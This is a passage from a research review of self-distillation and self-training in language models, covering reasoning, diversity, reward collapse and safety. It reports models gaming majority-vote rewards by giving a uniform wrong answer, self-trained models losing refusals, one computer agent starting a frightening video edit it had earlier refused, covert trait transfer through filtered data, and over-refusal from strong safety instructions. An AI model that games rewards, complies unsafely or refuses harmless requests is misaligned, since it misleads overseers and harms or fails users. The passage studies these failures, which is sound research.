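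A companion study, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removed expressions of doubt without showing the model a solution. The researchers told five models to reason "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 correct answers from each and fine-tuned each model on its own answers. All five did worse on AIME 2024. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three, which were not reasoning models and had scored under 17% before the fine-tuning, solved between two and four fewer of the competition's 30 problems.

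This comes closer to isolating doubt, though the selection of problems may also have contributed. Problems that a model can solve without rechecking are probably easier than average, so the training may have taught the models to treat every problem as easy.

Another experiment in the companion study involved no training. The researchers took failed attempts by two models that rarely recheck their work, cut them off partway, inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer, although the added words didn't indicate where the mistake was. When the researchers cut attempts off near the end and added nothing, the models almost never recovered.

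On-policy self-distillation can lower mathematics scores even though the student writes the text and the self-teacher only grades it. Kim and colleagues trained models with SDPO and GRPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GRPO raised the AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions lowered it to roughly 32%, a relative fall of about 40%. The relative fall was 46% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 12% for an 8-billion-parameter one, both in thinking mode. Removing the reasoning from the solutions reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

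As in Wang and colleagues' comparison, SDPO's learning rate was ten times GRPO's. When Kim and colleagues also ran SDPO at GRPO's rate, the decline was slower, but the model ended up with the same reasoning behaviour. The higher learning rate was therefore not the main cause of the decline, at least in this experiment.

To test whether losing doubt words causes the decline, Kim and colleagues changed GRPO to replace the advantage A with the smaller of A and −0.5 wherever the model wrote one of the ten words. In a successful attempt with an advantage of 0.75, ordinary tokens still received 0.75, but every "wait" received −0.5. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. The researchers suggest that the damage was smaller because a list of ten words does not cover every way to express doubt.

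The experiment is good evidence that suppressing doubt does harm, since it involves no self-teacher and no solution. But the penalty also applies to parts of correct answers, which could disrupt training whichever words are penalised. Penalising ten equally common neutral words would show how much of the decline is specific to doubt.

### When shorter reasoning is better

Hübotter and colleagues regard "Hmm" and "Wait" as filler. In their tests on chemistry questions, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct was more accurate after SDPO than after GRPO, and its answers were up to 11 times shorter. One multiple-choice question was about how a molecule divides between octanol and water. The GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 uses of "Wait" and a statement that it was "going in circles", and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens.

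Kim and colleagues suggest that both results are right and differ because of how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, and the same types appear in training and testing. The programming set has 131 problems, which were used for both training and testing. The mathematics runs used about 14,000 different problems, and the tests came from other sources.

To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and shortened answers by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On AIME and MATH-500, GRPO improved as the number of training problems grew. SDPO hurt performance most with the fewest training problems, and even training on the full set left the model below its starting score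 on AIME.

Variety in the training data therefore does not cause the damage on new problems. A model given only familiar kinds of problem can safely skip its checks, and SDPO quickly trains it to do so. The checks help when a problem is new or difficult. In the run on the full set, the same Qwen3-8B model gained six points on AMC, the easier competition, with answers half as long, but lost two points on AIME.

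In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) add that the result depends on how long a model may reason during the test. They trained five reasoning models with OPSD on mathematics, using full solutions as context, and tested them on 90 problems from three competitions. With a limit of 38,912 tokens per answer, average accuracy fell for all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. When they retested three of the models with a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the trained versions did as well as the originals or better, because they finished sooner.

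This may explain an apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, whose SDPO training on mathematics raised an AIME score. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, what appears to be the same four-billion-parameter model scored 80.4% on AIME 2024 before self-distillation and 78.7% after. Wang and colleagues' starting score was 32.71%. The difference in starting scores suggests that a length limit cut off many of the original model's answers in Wang and colleagues' tests. If so, shorter answers alone could have raised the score.

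Kaur and colleagues capped training answers at 4,096 tokens, which could itself have taught the models to be brief. To separate this effect from that of the solution, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an eight-billion-parameter teacher under the same limit. From a starting average of 37.2%, the student rose to 39.2% when the larger teacher was not given the solution and fell to 35.0% when it was. A self-teacher given the solution lowered the average to 30.8%. The solution therefore affected the result even with a stronger teacher.

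Kaur and colleagues also counted "forks", positions where the teacher gives no single token a probability of 25% or more. In a reasoning model's text, the median share of forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher saw the full solution. In text from a model that answers directly, the share stayed near 6% whatever the teacher saw. Self-distillation harms reasoning models more, possibly because they have more points where they can change course and the solution removes many of them.

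Variety may not be the full explanation. Kim and colleagues changed the number of mathematics problems, which also changed how often the model repeated each one. Chemistry questions may also need less rechecking than competition mathematics, however varied they are. Training on many more types of chemistry question, then testing on types the model had not practised, would help to separate these explanations.

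### Doubt words and calibrated confidence

Doubt in a model's reasoning is different from calibrated confidence in its final answer. The word "wait" marks a point where the model may go back over a step. A model could write "wait" many times and still state a wrong answer as fact, or it could reason without hesitation and then report only 60% confidence in its answer.

Kim and colleagues measured doubt in the reasoning by counting the ten words and by having GPT-5.4 count every expression of uncertainty it could find. GPT-5.4's count averaged 21.4 per answer before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO, so the decline after SDPO does not depend on which words they chose to count.

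They also measured token entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the DeepSeek model, average entropy rose from 0.378 to 0.401 with GRPO and fell to 0.248 with SDPO. They interpret the fall as a real reduction in the model's internal uncertainty. However, token entropy also reflects choices of wording, so low entropy does not mean the model is confident of its answer. In Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, SDPO barely changed entropy, which was 0.100 before training and 0.099 after.

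Words of doubt are a poor guide to whether a model's reasoning has gone wrong. In the companion study, Kim and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine rechecks that four reasoning models had made without any visible error. On average, only 24% of these rechecks came when the reasoning was on a wrong path. The researchers argue that even such an unreliable signal is useful, because without it the model would have no reason to look for a hidden mistake.

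Removing false alarms could bring a model's expressed doubt closer to its real error rate. The DeepSeek model's results suggest the opposite, since after SDPO it made more mistakes on AIME and expressed less doubt, but this comparison does not measure calibration. A direct test would be to ask each model, before and after training, how likely its final answer is to be right, and compare its replies with its accuracy.

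### How much the solution itself contributes

If the solution in the teacher's prompt suppresses useful doubt, it matters whether the training needs that solution. Zhang and colleagues had already found that much of OPSD's gain on a small model came from the teacher's thinking mode. Two studies from August 2026 then gave the teacher a solution to a different problem, so its prompt still contained a worked solution but not the answer to the problem at hand.

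Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tried several contexts on a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student. These are its scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 48 answers to each problem:

| Teacher's extra context | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8% |
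| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% |
| That algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% |
| A longer version of the correct algebra solution | 33.9% |
| Final answer only | 18.7% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 5.2% |
| Nothing | 1.2% |

The model scored 23.2% before training. It improved when the teacher's prompt contained any substantial mathematics solution, even a wrong solution to an unrelated problem. Prompt length alone does not explain the improvement, because the physics solutions made the model worse and the longer algebra solution helped slightly less than the short one. An eight-billion-parameter model improved from 28.5% to 55.8% with solutions to other problems, but only to 45.0% with the right ones.

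In the last row of the table, training nearly destroyed the model's ability. This is puzzling, because a teacher with the same weights and mode and no extra information should have almost nothing to teach the student. Something else in the procedure, such as the wording of the teacher's prompt or the cap on the loss, probably caused the damage. Good examples may have helped partly by counteracting this effect.

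Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained Qwen3 models on 10,000 mathematics or 10,000 science problems and tested them with thinking mode off. These are the average scores for the eight-billion-parameter model on four tests after each kind of training:

| Teacher | After mathematics training | After science training |
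|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Thinking off, right solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Thinking off, solution to another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking on, right solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking on, no solution | 60.3 | 60.8 |

With a thinking teacher, the solution made almost no difference to either average. Smaller models gave mixed results. After mathematics training with a thinking teacher, the correct solution improved some competition scores for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. After science training, the smallest model did better on all three science tests without the solution.

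One explanation is that the training brings out reasoning the model can already do. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B scored 25.0% on AIME 2024, and the best of Shrestha and Tessier's students reached 71.9%. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, the untrained model scored 75.8% with thinking mode on. Shrestha and Tessier also found that the students' predictions shifted more towards the original model's thinking-mode predictions than in the direction the solution suggested. But the alignment was much the same when they substituted the context from another problem, so it does not establish the cause.

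This explanation would also account for the different results on reasoning models. A student with thinking mode off has unused ability that training can recover. The models that Kaur and colleagues trained already reasoned at length, so they had less to gain from training and more useful checks to lose.

Both August studies trained each version of the model only once and used only Qwen3 models. Differences in results between similar contexts, such as correct and faulty algebra, could therefore be due to chance. The results concern reasoning skills, not new facts.

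### Habits copied from the teacher's prompt

The student can copy the length of the teacher's answers without their accuracy, as well as phrases such as "Based on the text…" that make sense only with the teacher's prompt. When Kaur and colleagues put the full solution in the original model's prompt, its answers became much shorter, and in at least one of 16 attempts it still solved most of the problems it had solved before, and often more. The trained student, which had to work without the solution, also gave shorter answers, but its advantage was smaller at short length limits and disappeared or reversed at long ones.

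Some contexts had the opposite effect on length. After training with the 1 + 1 example, Ichihara and colleagues' student wrote 19,029 tokens on average, compared with 6,979 after training with varied mathematics solutions. After training with physics solutions, the student formatted its final answers less reliably and repeated itself endlessly in many answers. The context can therefore change how a model writes even when it contains nothing about the problem.

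### Fewer different ways to reach an answer

Self-distillation can also narrow the range of approaches that a model tries. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the version of SDPO in which the self-teacher sees one of the model's own successful attempts. They compared it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions in four sciences, with three training runs for each method:

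| Model | Method | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | SDPO | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | SDPO | 69.1% | 75.5% |

SDPO did better than GRPO on a single attempt, but extra attempts helped it less. Giving each student three self-teachers, each with a different successful attempt, did not close the gap. But multiple-choice questions are a weak test of variety, because random guessing among four options would find the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. GRPO's advantage may therefore partly reflect more varied guesses.

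A second task measured variety directly. The model had to find a path through a graph in which each branch belonged to one category, such as birds or fruits. More than one branch led to the target, some by shorter routes than others. Nicolicioiu and colleagues counted the categories used across 64 answers, and the self-distilled model used the fewest. It did well on ordinary graphs but failed completely on a harder set that required it to have learned several routes. GRPO with an extra reward for varied routes did better on this set than GRPO alone.

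Their theory explains how this narrowing can happen. Let π₀ be the original model, c a successful attempt in the self-teacher's prompt and β the weight of a penalty for moving away from π₀. With reverse KL, the best student is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( [1 / (1 + β)] · average over c of ln( π₀(y | x, c) / π₀(y | x) ) )

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 keeps the relative probabilities of correct answers the same, but self-distillation multiplies an answer's probability by a larger factor if the answer resembles the attempts the self-teacher is usually given.

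Suppose a model has only two methods for a problem, both correct, and uses the common one three times as often as the rare one. Reinforcement learning would keep the ratio at 3 to 1. With self-distillation, three quarters of the successful attempts in the self-teacher's prompt use the common method. If an example of a method multiplies its odds against the other by four, the average change in log-odds is (0.75 − 0.25) × ln 4 = ln 2. With β = 0, the ratio doubles to 6 to 1. A second round of training would take it to about 16 to 1.

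More varied demonstrations did not solve the problem in practice. On the graph task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues gave the self-teacher sets of correct answers from other models, ranging from uniform to varied, and every student still ended up with little variety. In the science experiment, token entropy would not have revealed the loss of variety, because the self-distilled models had higher entropy than those trained with GRPO.

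The effect may be different when the context is an error message, which responds to the student's own attempt and does not favour a particular method, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test this. Hübotter and colleagues found that also including the student's failed program in the self-teacher's prompt reduced variety. With the failed program included, 30% of the self-teacher's new programs produced the same output as the failed one, compared with 10% without it.

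Shenfeld and colleagues found no such narrowing with SDFT, but they compared it with SFT and the original model, not with GRPO. A method can solve more problems than the original model and still gain less than GRPO from repeated attempts. The choice of divergence may also matter, because SDFT uses forward KL, which averages the self-teacher's probabilities directly and would move the 3 to 1 ratio in the example only to about 4 to 1.

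## Safety and quality audits of models that train themselves

Most comparisons so far measure accuracy but not refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and compared their responses with those of the same models before that training. The self-trained models were less safe on every benchmark, though the comparison cannot show whether the self-generated data was the cause.

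### Refusals after training on self-made tasks

Most of the results concern Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing coding tasks and solving them. The method checks solutions by running the code, so it needs no human examples. Shao and colleagues tested four published Absolute Zero models and the Qwen2.5 models they came from. In the table, scores on the first three benchmarks are the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe reply, and the RedCode-Gen score is the percentage of requests for risky code that the model refused.

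| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| 14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| 7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| 14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell, while the models became more capable. The smaller Coder model's score on MATH-500, for example, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. Shao and colleagues also ran the training themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe replies declined gradually over the run.

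Similar declines occurred in two other systems. One was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on planning tasks in environments it had generated. The other was SEAgent, a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on its recent failures. The share of risky tasks in which SEAgent completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Before self-training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it opened an editor and started the task.

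Some of the decline in safety may reflect greater skill. A garbled answer to a harmful request does no harm, so a model can look less safe simply because its answers have improved. Two of the Absolute Zero models also started from base models, which had no assistant training and so few learned refusals to lose. But skill does not explain why the Coder models almost stopped refusing requests for risky code. A judge model that rated intentions separately from success also found more unsafe intentions in SEAgent in most categories of risk.

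In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero or EVOL-RL, which selects answers by majority vote. After EVOL-RL, refusals on 520 harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for a Qwen3 model, from 98.7% to 75.4% for a Gemma 2 model and from 96.2% to 72.1% for a Llama 3.2 model. Most of the drop occurred in the first 200 steps, and Absolute Zero had a similar effect.

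### Whether self-made data is the cause

Both studies compare a model before and after training. This shows that a developer should retest refusals, but not that self-training caused the damage, since any training on a narrow skill might have done the same. Shao and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data from other sources can weaken refusals. A proper control would train the same starting model for equally long, with the same algorithm, on coding problems from an outside source.

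Neither study's main experiments include such a control. Liu and colleagues compare ordinary self-training with versions that add protection for refusals. In their closest experiment, Shao and colleagues kept the data source the same and changed the training method. They collected the problems that the 7-billion-parameter Coder model had solved correctly during self-training and used them for supervised fine-tuning of the original model. This lowered the model's HarmBench score from 70.5% to 52.25%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 63.5%.

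Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the self-generated data, and suggest that pressure to improve at the task is the main cause. The result shows that the training method matters, and fits the earlier evidence that SFT changes a model more than on-policy reinforcement learning does. But we can't tell from it whether outside data would have been better or worse.

### Rewarding the majority answer

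Absolute Zero can check its answers by running code. When no such check exists, a model can instead treat agreement among its own answers as a sign of correctness. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, did this for mathematics:

1. The model writes 32 answers to each problem.
2. A program finds the most common final answer.
3. Every attempt that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
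4. Reinforcement learning updates the model, which then writes the next batch.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can raise accuracy because a vote is often more reliable than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong ones, the right answer will usually win the vote. Training then makes the model more likely to give the winning answer in a single attempt.

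Shafayat and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on three sets of problems, rewarding it for agreeing with itself. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on competition problems it had not practised. On two of the sets, the result matched training with the true answers. On the third, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Since all its attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward.

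*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel after deriving the right formula. Both attempts earned full reward because all the model's other attempts at the same question had also ended in 0.

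Short runs do not usually end in collapse. *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training on the test questions, without their answers, raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark pairs. The reward can still become uninformative. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way on AIME 2024. Its answers converged much faster than under training with true answers, and its accuracy stopped improving at around step 125.

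The voting rule also affects whether a model admits ignorance. Shafayat and colleagues count votes only from attempts where a program can extract an answer. An attempt that ends with "I cannot tell" would therefore earn nothing, even if the question had no answer. This rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, though their experiments do not test whether models guess more as a result.

### From rising accuracy to collapse

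He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate what the reward does to a single question. They use the same formula for the best next model as SDFT's derivation, with β again the price of moving away from the current one. If p is the probability of the majority answer, its new probability would be

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 40%, the right one 35%, and all others combined 25%, and that e^(1/β) is 4. One full round raises the wrong answer to 73% and cuts the right one to 16%. A second round takes them to 91% and 5%. The right answer would have gained just as much if it had started at 40%. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but He and colleagues prove that a model whose majority answer never changes will end up always giving that answer.

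He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong.

On a large set of problems, the same base model at first did at least as well when trained with majority votes as with true answers, but its performance then declined. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

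In runs of 600 steps each, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. In one run, the majority vote was wrong on nearly all of the 32 training problems, yet the model improved on competition problems outside the training set. The calculation for a single question explains neither result because it leaves out how training on one question affects the others.

### How questions affect one another

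Training on one question affects the model's output on others because they share the model's weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that a question's own training signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions in the same batch. In the first batch for a four-billion-parameter model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

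Wrong majority votes did little damage because their errors pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while correct votes reinforced one another. In five models, majority votes and true answers gave average updates in the same direction, within the margin of error. Random errors in the rewards mainly shrink the update. If each reward has a probability ε of being wrong, the average update is (1 − 2ε) times its normal size, so a 30% error rate shrinks it to 40% of that size without changing its direction.

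Errors that follow a common rule do not cancel. Wilson and colleagues applied the same share of wrong rewards to the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The update no longer pointed in the right direction, because every question pushed the model towards shorter answers. A reward that discouraged expressions of doubt on every question could have a similar effect. Even ordinary majority votes led to worse final results on held-out problems than training on true answers.

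Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains how a common error can grow during training. In his simplest model, each question has two possible answers and receives three votes. If p is the probability of the preferred answer, the average push towards it is

F(p) = p · (1 − p) · (2p − 1)

This push is spread over N questions, so each question settles on its answer more slowly when N is large. A bias shared by all the questions, such as a preference for the answer 0, collects a signal from every question and grows at a rate that does not depend on N. More questions therefore give the bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. Collapse begins at approximately

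N = ln(1/δ) / ( λ² · ln( F_max / F(p) ) )

Here δ is the initial size of the shared bias, λ is how strongly the bias affects each question, and F_max is 0.096, the largest possible push. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a model that gives its preferred answer 60% of the time would collapse at about 660 questions. At 70%, it would take about 3,400. Above 79%, a small shared bias shrinks, so the model would not collapse however many questions there were.

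Ding tested the explanation in a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. The formula ranked individual runs by risk, but its predictions of which would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The theory is therefore a plausible explanation for the effect of dataset size, but developers cannot use it to determine how many questions are safe.

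### The limit set by the model's own judgement

A model's own verdicts can help train it only if it judges answers better than it writes them. Shafayat and colleagues call this difference the generation–verification gap, a term they take from Yuda Song and colleagues. One way to measure it is to subtract the accuracy of all the model's answers from the accuracy of those it would select.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, 40% contain mistakes it can recognise and 20% contain mistakes it cannot. If it discards the answers with mistakes it recognises, two thirds of the rest are right, 27 percentage points more than before. Once trained to reproduce these answers, the model is right two thirds of the time. It cannot recognise any of its remaining mistakes, so another round of filtering changes nothing. Majority voting reaches a similar limit when all the model's attempts at a question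 agree.

This limit can rise during training, because learning from one question can help with another. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which majority-vote training raised a model's accuracy on MATH-500, measured by a vote among 64 answers, from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even its single attempts were more accurate on average than the original vote, so that vote was clearly not a ceiling. Some of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in a readable form.

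Models that train themselves have more room to improve on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. In a study by He and colleagues, models judged their own solutions to Countdown, a number puzzle where checking takes only simple arithmetic. At around step 200, the accuracy of these judgments dropped as the models found wrong answers that passed their own checks. It then recovered, and performance on the puzzle kept improving. The score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model with instruction training rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so how much easier checking is than finding depends partly on how the developer words that prompt.

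He and colleagues expect more from outside checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, because these do not become less reliable as the model changes. Privileged context helps self-distillation in a similar way when it adds information the student lacks. Neither is readily available for every deployment behaviour. For example, no program can decide whether a medical answer needed a warning, and a model that can't recognise a dangerous answer has no basis for training itself to avoid one.

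### Model collapse over generations

In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that when each new model trained on text written by the previous one, quality declined over generations and rare content disappeared first. If one text in a thousand mentions a subject, a random sample of a thousand texts has a 37% chance of leaving it out. A model trained only on a sample without the subject is unlikely to pass it on to the next generation.

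The original experiments on model collapse largely replaced real data with generated text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that keeping the real data and adding the generated text to it can prevent the collapse. Ding treats the collapse of majority-vote training as a related but separate failure, which happens within one training run because the model can earn the reward without being right.

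### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that training on a model's output can pass on traits that do not appear in the text. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the sequences. The student also tended to name owls as its favourite animal. The same method can transmit harmful behaviour. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that this takes only one round of distillation and need not make the model less capable.

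Cloud and colleagues saw the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a possible reason. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and the student learns to reproduce that shift. Adding the shift to an untrained model largely reproduced the preference, and removing it from the teacher largely prevented the student from acquiring the preference.

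Self-distillation always meets the condition that teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, come closest to testing subliminal learning in this setting, using small models with about 160 million parameters. They trained a teacher on documents that presented bears as people's favourite animal. A student from the same base model then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher scored every token by reverse KL divergence. The student still acquired the preference after the researchers removed texts that mentioned bears or related words.

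Filtering the text did not prevent the transfer because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which can be high for a word that never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it. In a related experiment, a few hundred different texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did.

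Tang and colleagues found that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. They ran many experiments with number sequences and counted how often the student's preference exceeded that of every comparison model. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student had the same base model, with a typical increase of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of 0.8 points.

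None of these studies tests SDFT, OPSD or SDPO, and the result may not carry over directly. Tang and colleagues' teacher had learned its preference through extra training, so its weights differed from the student's. A self-teacher has the same weights as the student, or nearly the same, so the student already shares most of its traits. It could still pass on a trait that comes from the privileged context, such as the tone or carelessness of a demonstration. Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment shows that a teacher can pass on a trait it got from a prompt alone, though in that experiment the teacher wrote the training text.

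To test whether a self-teacher passes on unrelated preferences, an auditor could add a preference about animals to its prompt, train the student on mathematics and then ask the student about animals. Checking only the self-teacher's behaviour would not show how much of the preference the student had picked up. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements about bears from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher's own preference stayed about as strong, but much less of it passed to the student.

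## Trials that teach safety rules through the self-teacher

A self-teacher can pass on whatever behaviour its privileged context brings out, so developers can also use it to teach safe behaviour. They give the teacher a safety instruction or a written policy, and the student learns to behave as if it had the same text in its context.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024 for its o1 reasoning models, used a similar idea. A model wrote reasoning and answers with the relevant safety policies in its prompt, and a second model filtered them. OpenAI then removed the policies from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining answers. Next, it used reinforcement learning with a judge model that could read the policies. OpenAI reported that the models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. In 2026, several groups replaced the prewritten answers with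 on-policy self-distillation.

### The safety tax

Training a reasoning model to refuse can make it worse at reasoning, a loss known as the safety tax. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives the example of DirectRefusal, which fine-tunes models on short, standard refusals. This can restore refusals while substantially weakening reasoning.

A common explanation is that the refusals are unlike anything the model would write itself. *ThinkSafe* (2026) therefore describes a method in which the model writes its own refusals. The model's prompt contains a harmful request and an instruction to refuse. A separate classifier keeps the safe answers, and the model trains on them with the instruction removed from the prompt.

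*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training a model on its own answers still weakens its other abilities when the answers were written before training began, because this makes the training off-policy. The paper's alternative, OPSA, adapts on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) to safety.

### How OPSA chooses its safety instruction

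In mathematics, the self-teacher can use a reference solution, but a harmful request has no equivalent. OPSA looks for an instruction that changes the model's behaviour as much as possible:

1. GPT-5.5 writes 30 safety instructions that vary in strength, length, framing, detail and the style of refusal they request.
2. The original model answers a set of harmful requests with and without each instruction, and a classifier labels the answers safe or unsafe.
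3. The researchers choose the instruction with the highest "teacher flip rate".
4. The student answers harmful and harmless requests without any instruction, and a frozen copy of the original model grades each token. The copy's prompt contains the chosen instruction for harmful requests and an instruction to help for harmless ones.

For an instruction c, the flip rate is

TFR(c) = (harmful requests answered unsafely without c but safely with c) / (all harmful requests)

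On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, a one-sentence instruction never to comply with harmful prompts had a flip rate of 11%. A longer instruction that allowed only a brief refusal and ruled out safer or educational versions of the answer had a flip rate of 77.5%. The student gave harmful answers to 73.0% of HarmBench requests after training with the one-sentence instruction, and to 5.1% after training with the longer one.

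A model needs little reasoning to obey an order to refuse, although Fu and colleagues present the search as a way to activate safety reasoning. The self-teacher also doesn't have to judge which requests are harmful, because the training data already label them and the label determines which instruction it receives. The student has to learn to recognise harmful requests from the request alone.

The flip rate also leaves out harmless requests, so the search could select an instruction that makes the model refuse everything. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose with the flip rate in Fu and colleagues' detailed results, although they report that it did not. On WildBenign, a set of harmless requests, the Qwen3-0.6B student refused 0.3% after training with the weak instruction and 23.5% after training with the strong one. The two other models in this test showed the same pattern.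 These runs used only 96 harmful requests, and over-refusal varied widely with the number of harmless requests in the training data.

### What OPSA gains and costs

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained five reasoning models on 40,000 prompts from a dataset called SafeChain. They compared OPSA with ThinkSafe and with SFT on the dataset's original answers, which a 70-billion-parameter model had written. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA:

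| Model | Harmful requests answered harmfully | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
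| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Fu and colleagues highlight gains of 8.85 points for R1-Distill-1.5B and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. These are OPSA's advantages over ThinkSafe on a combined score:

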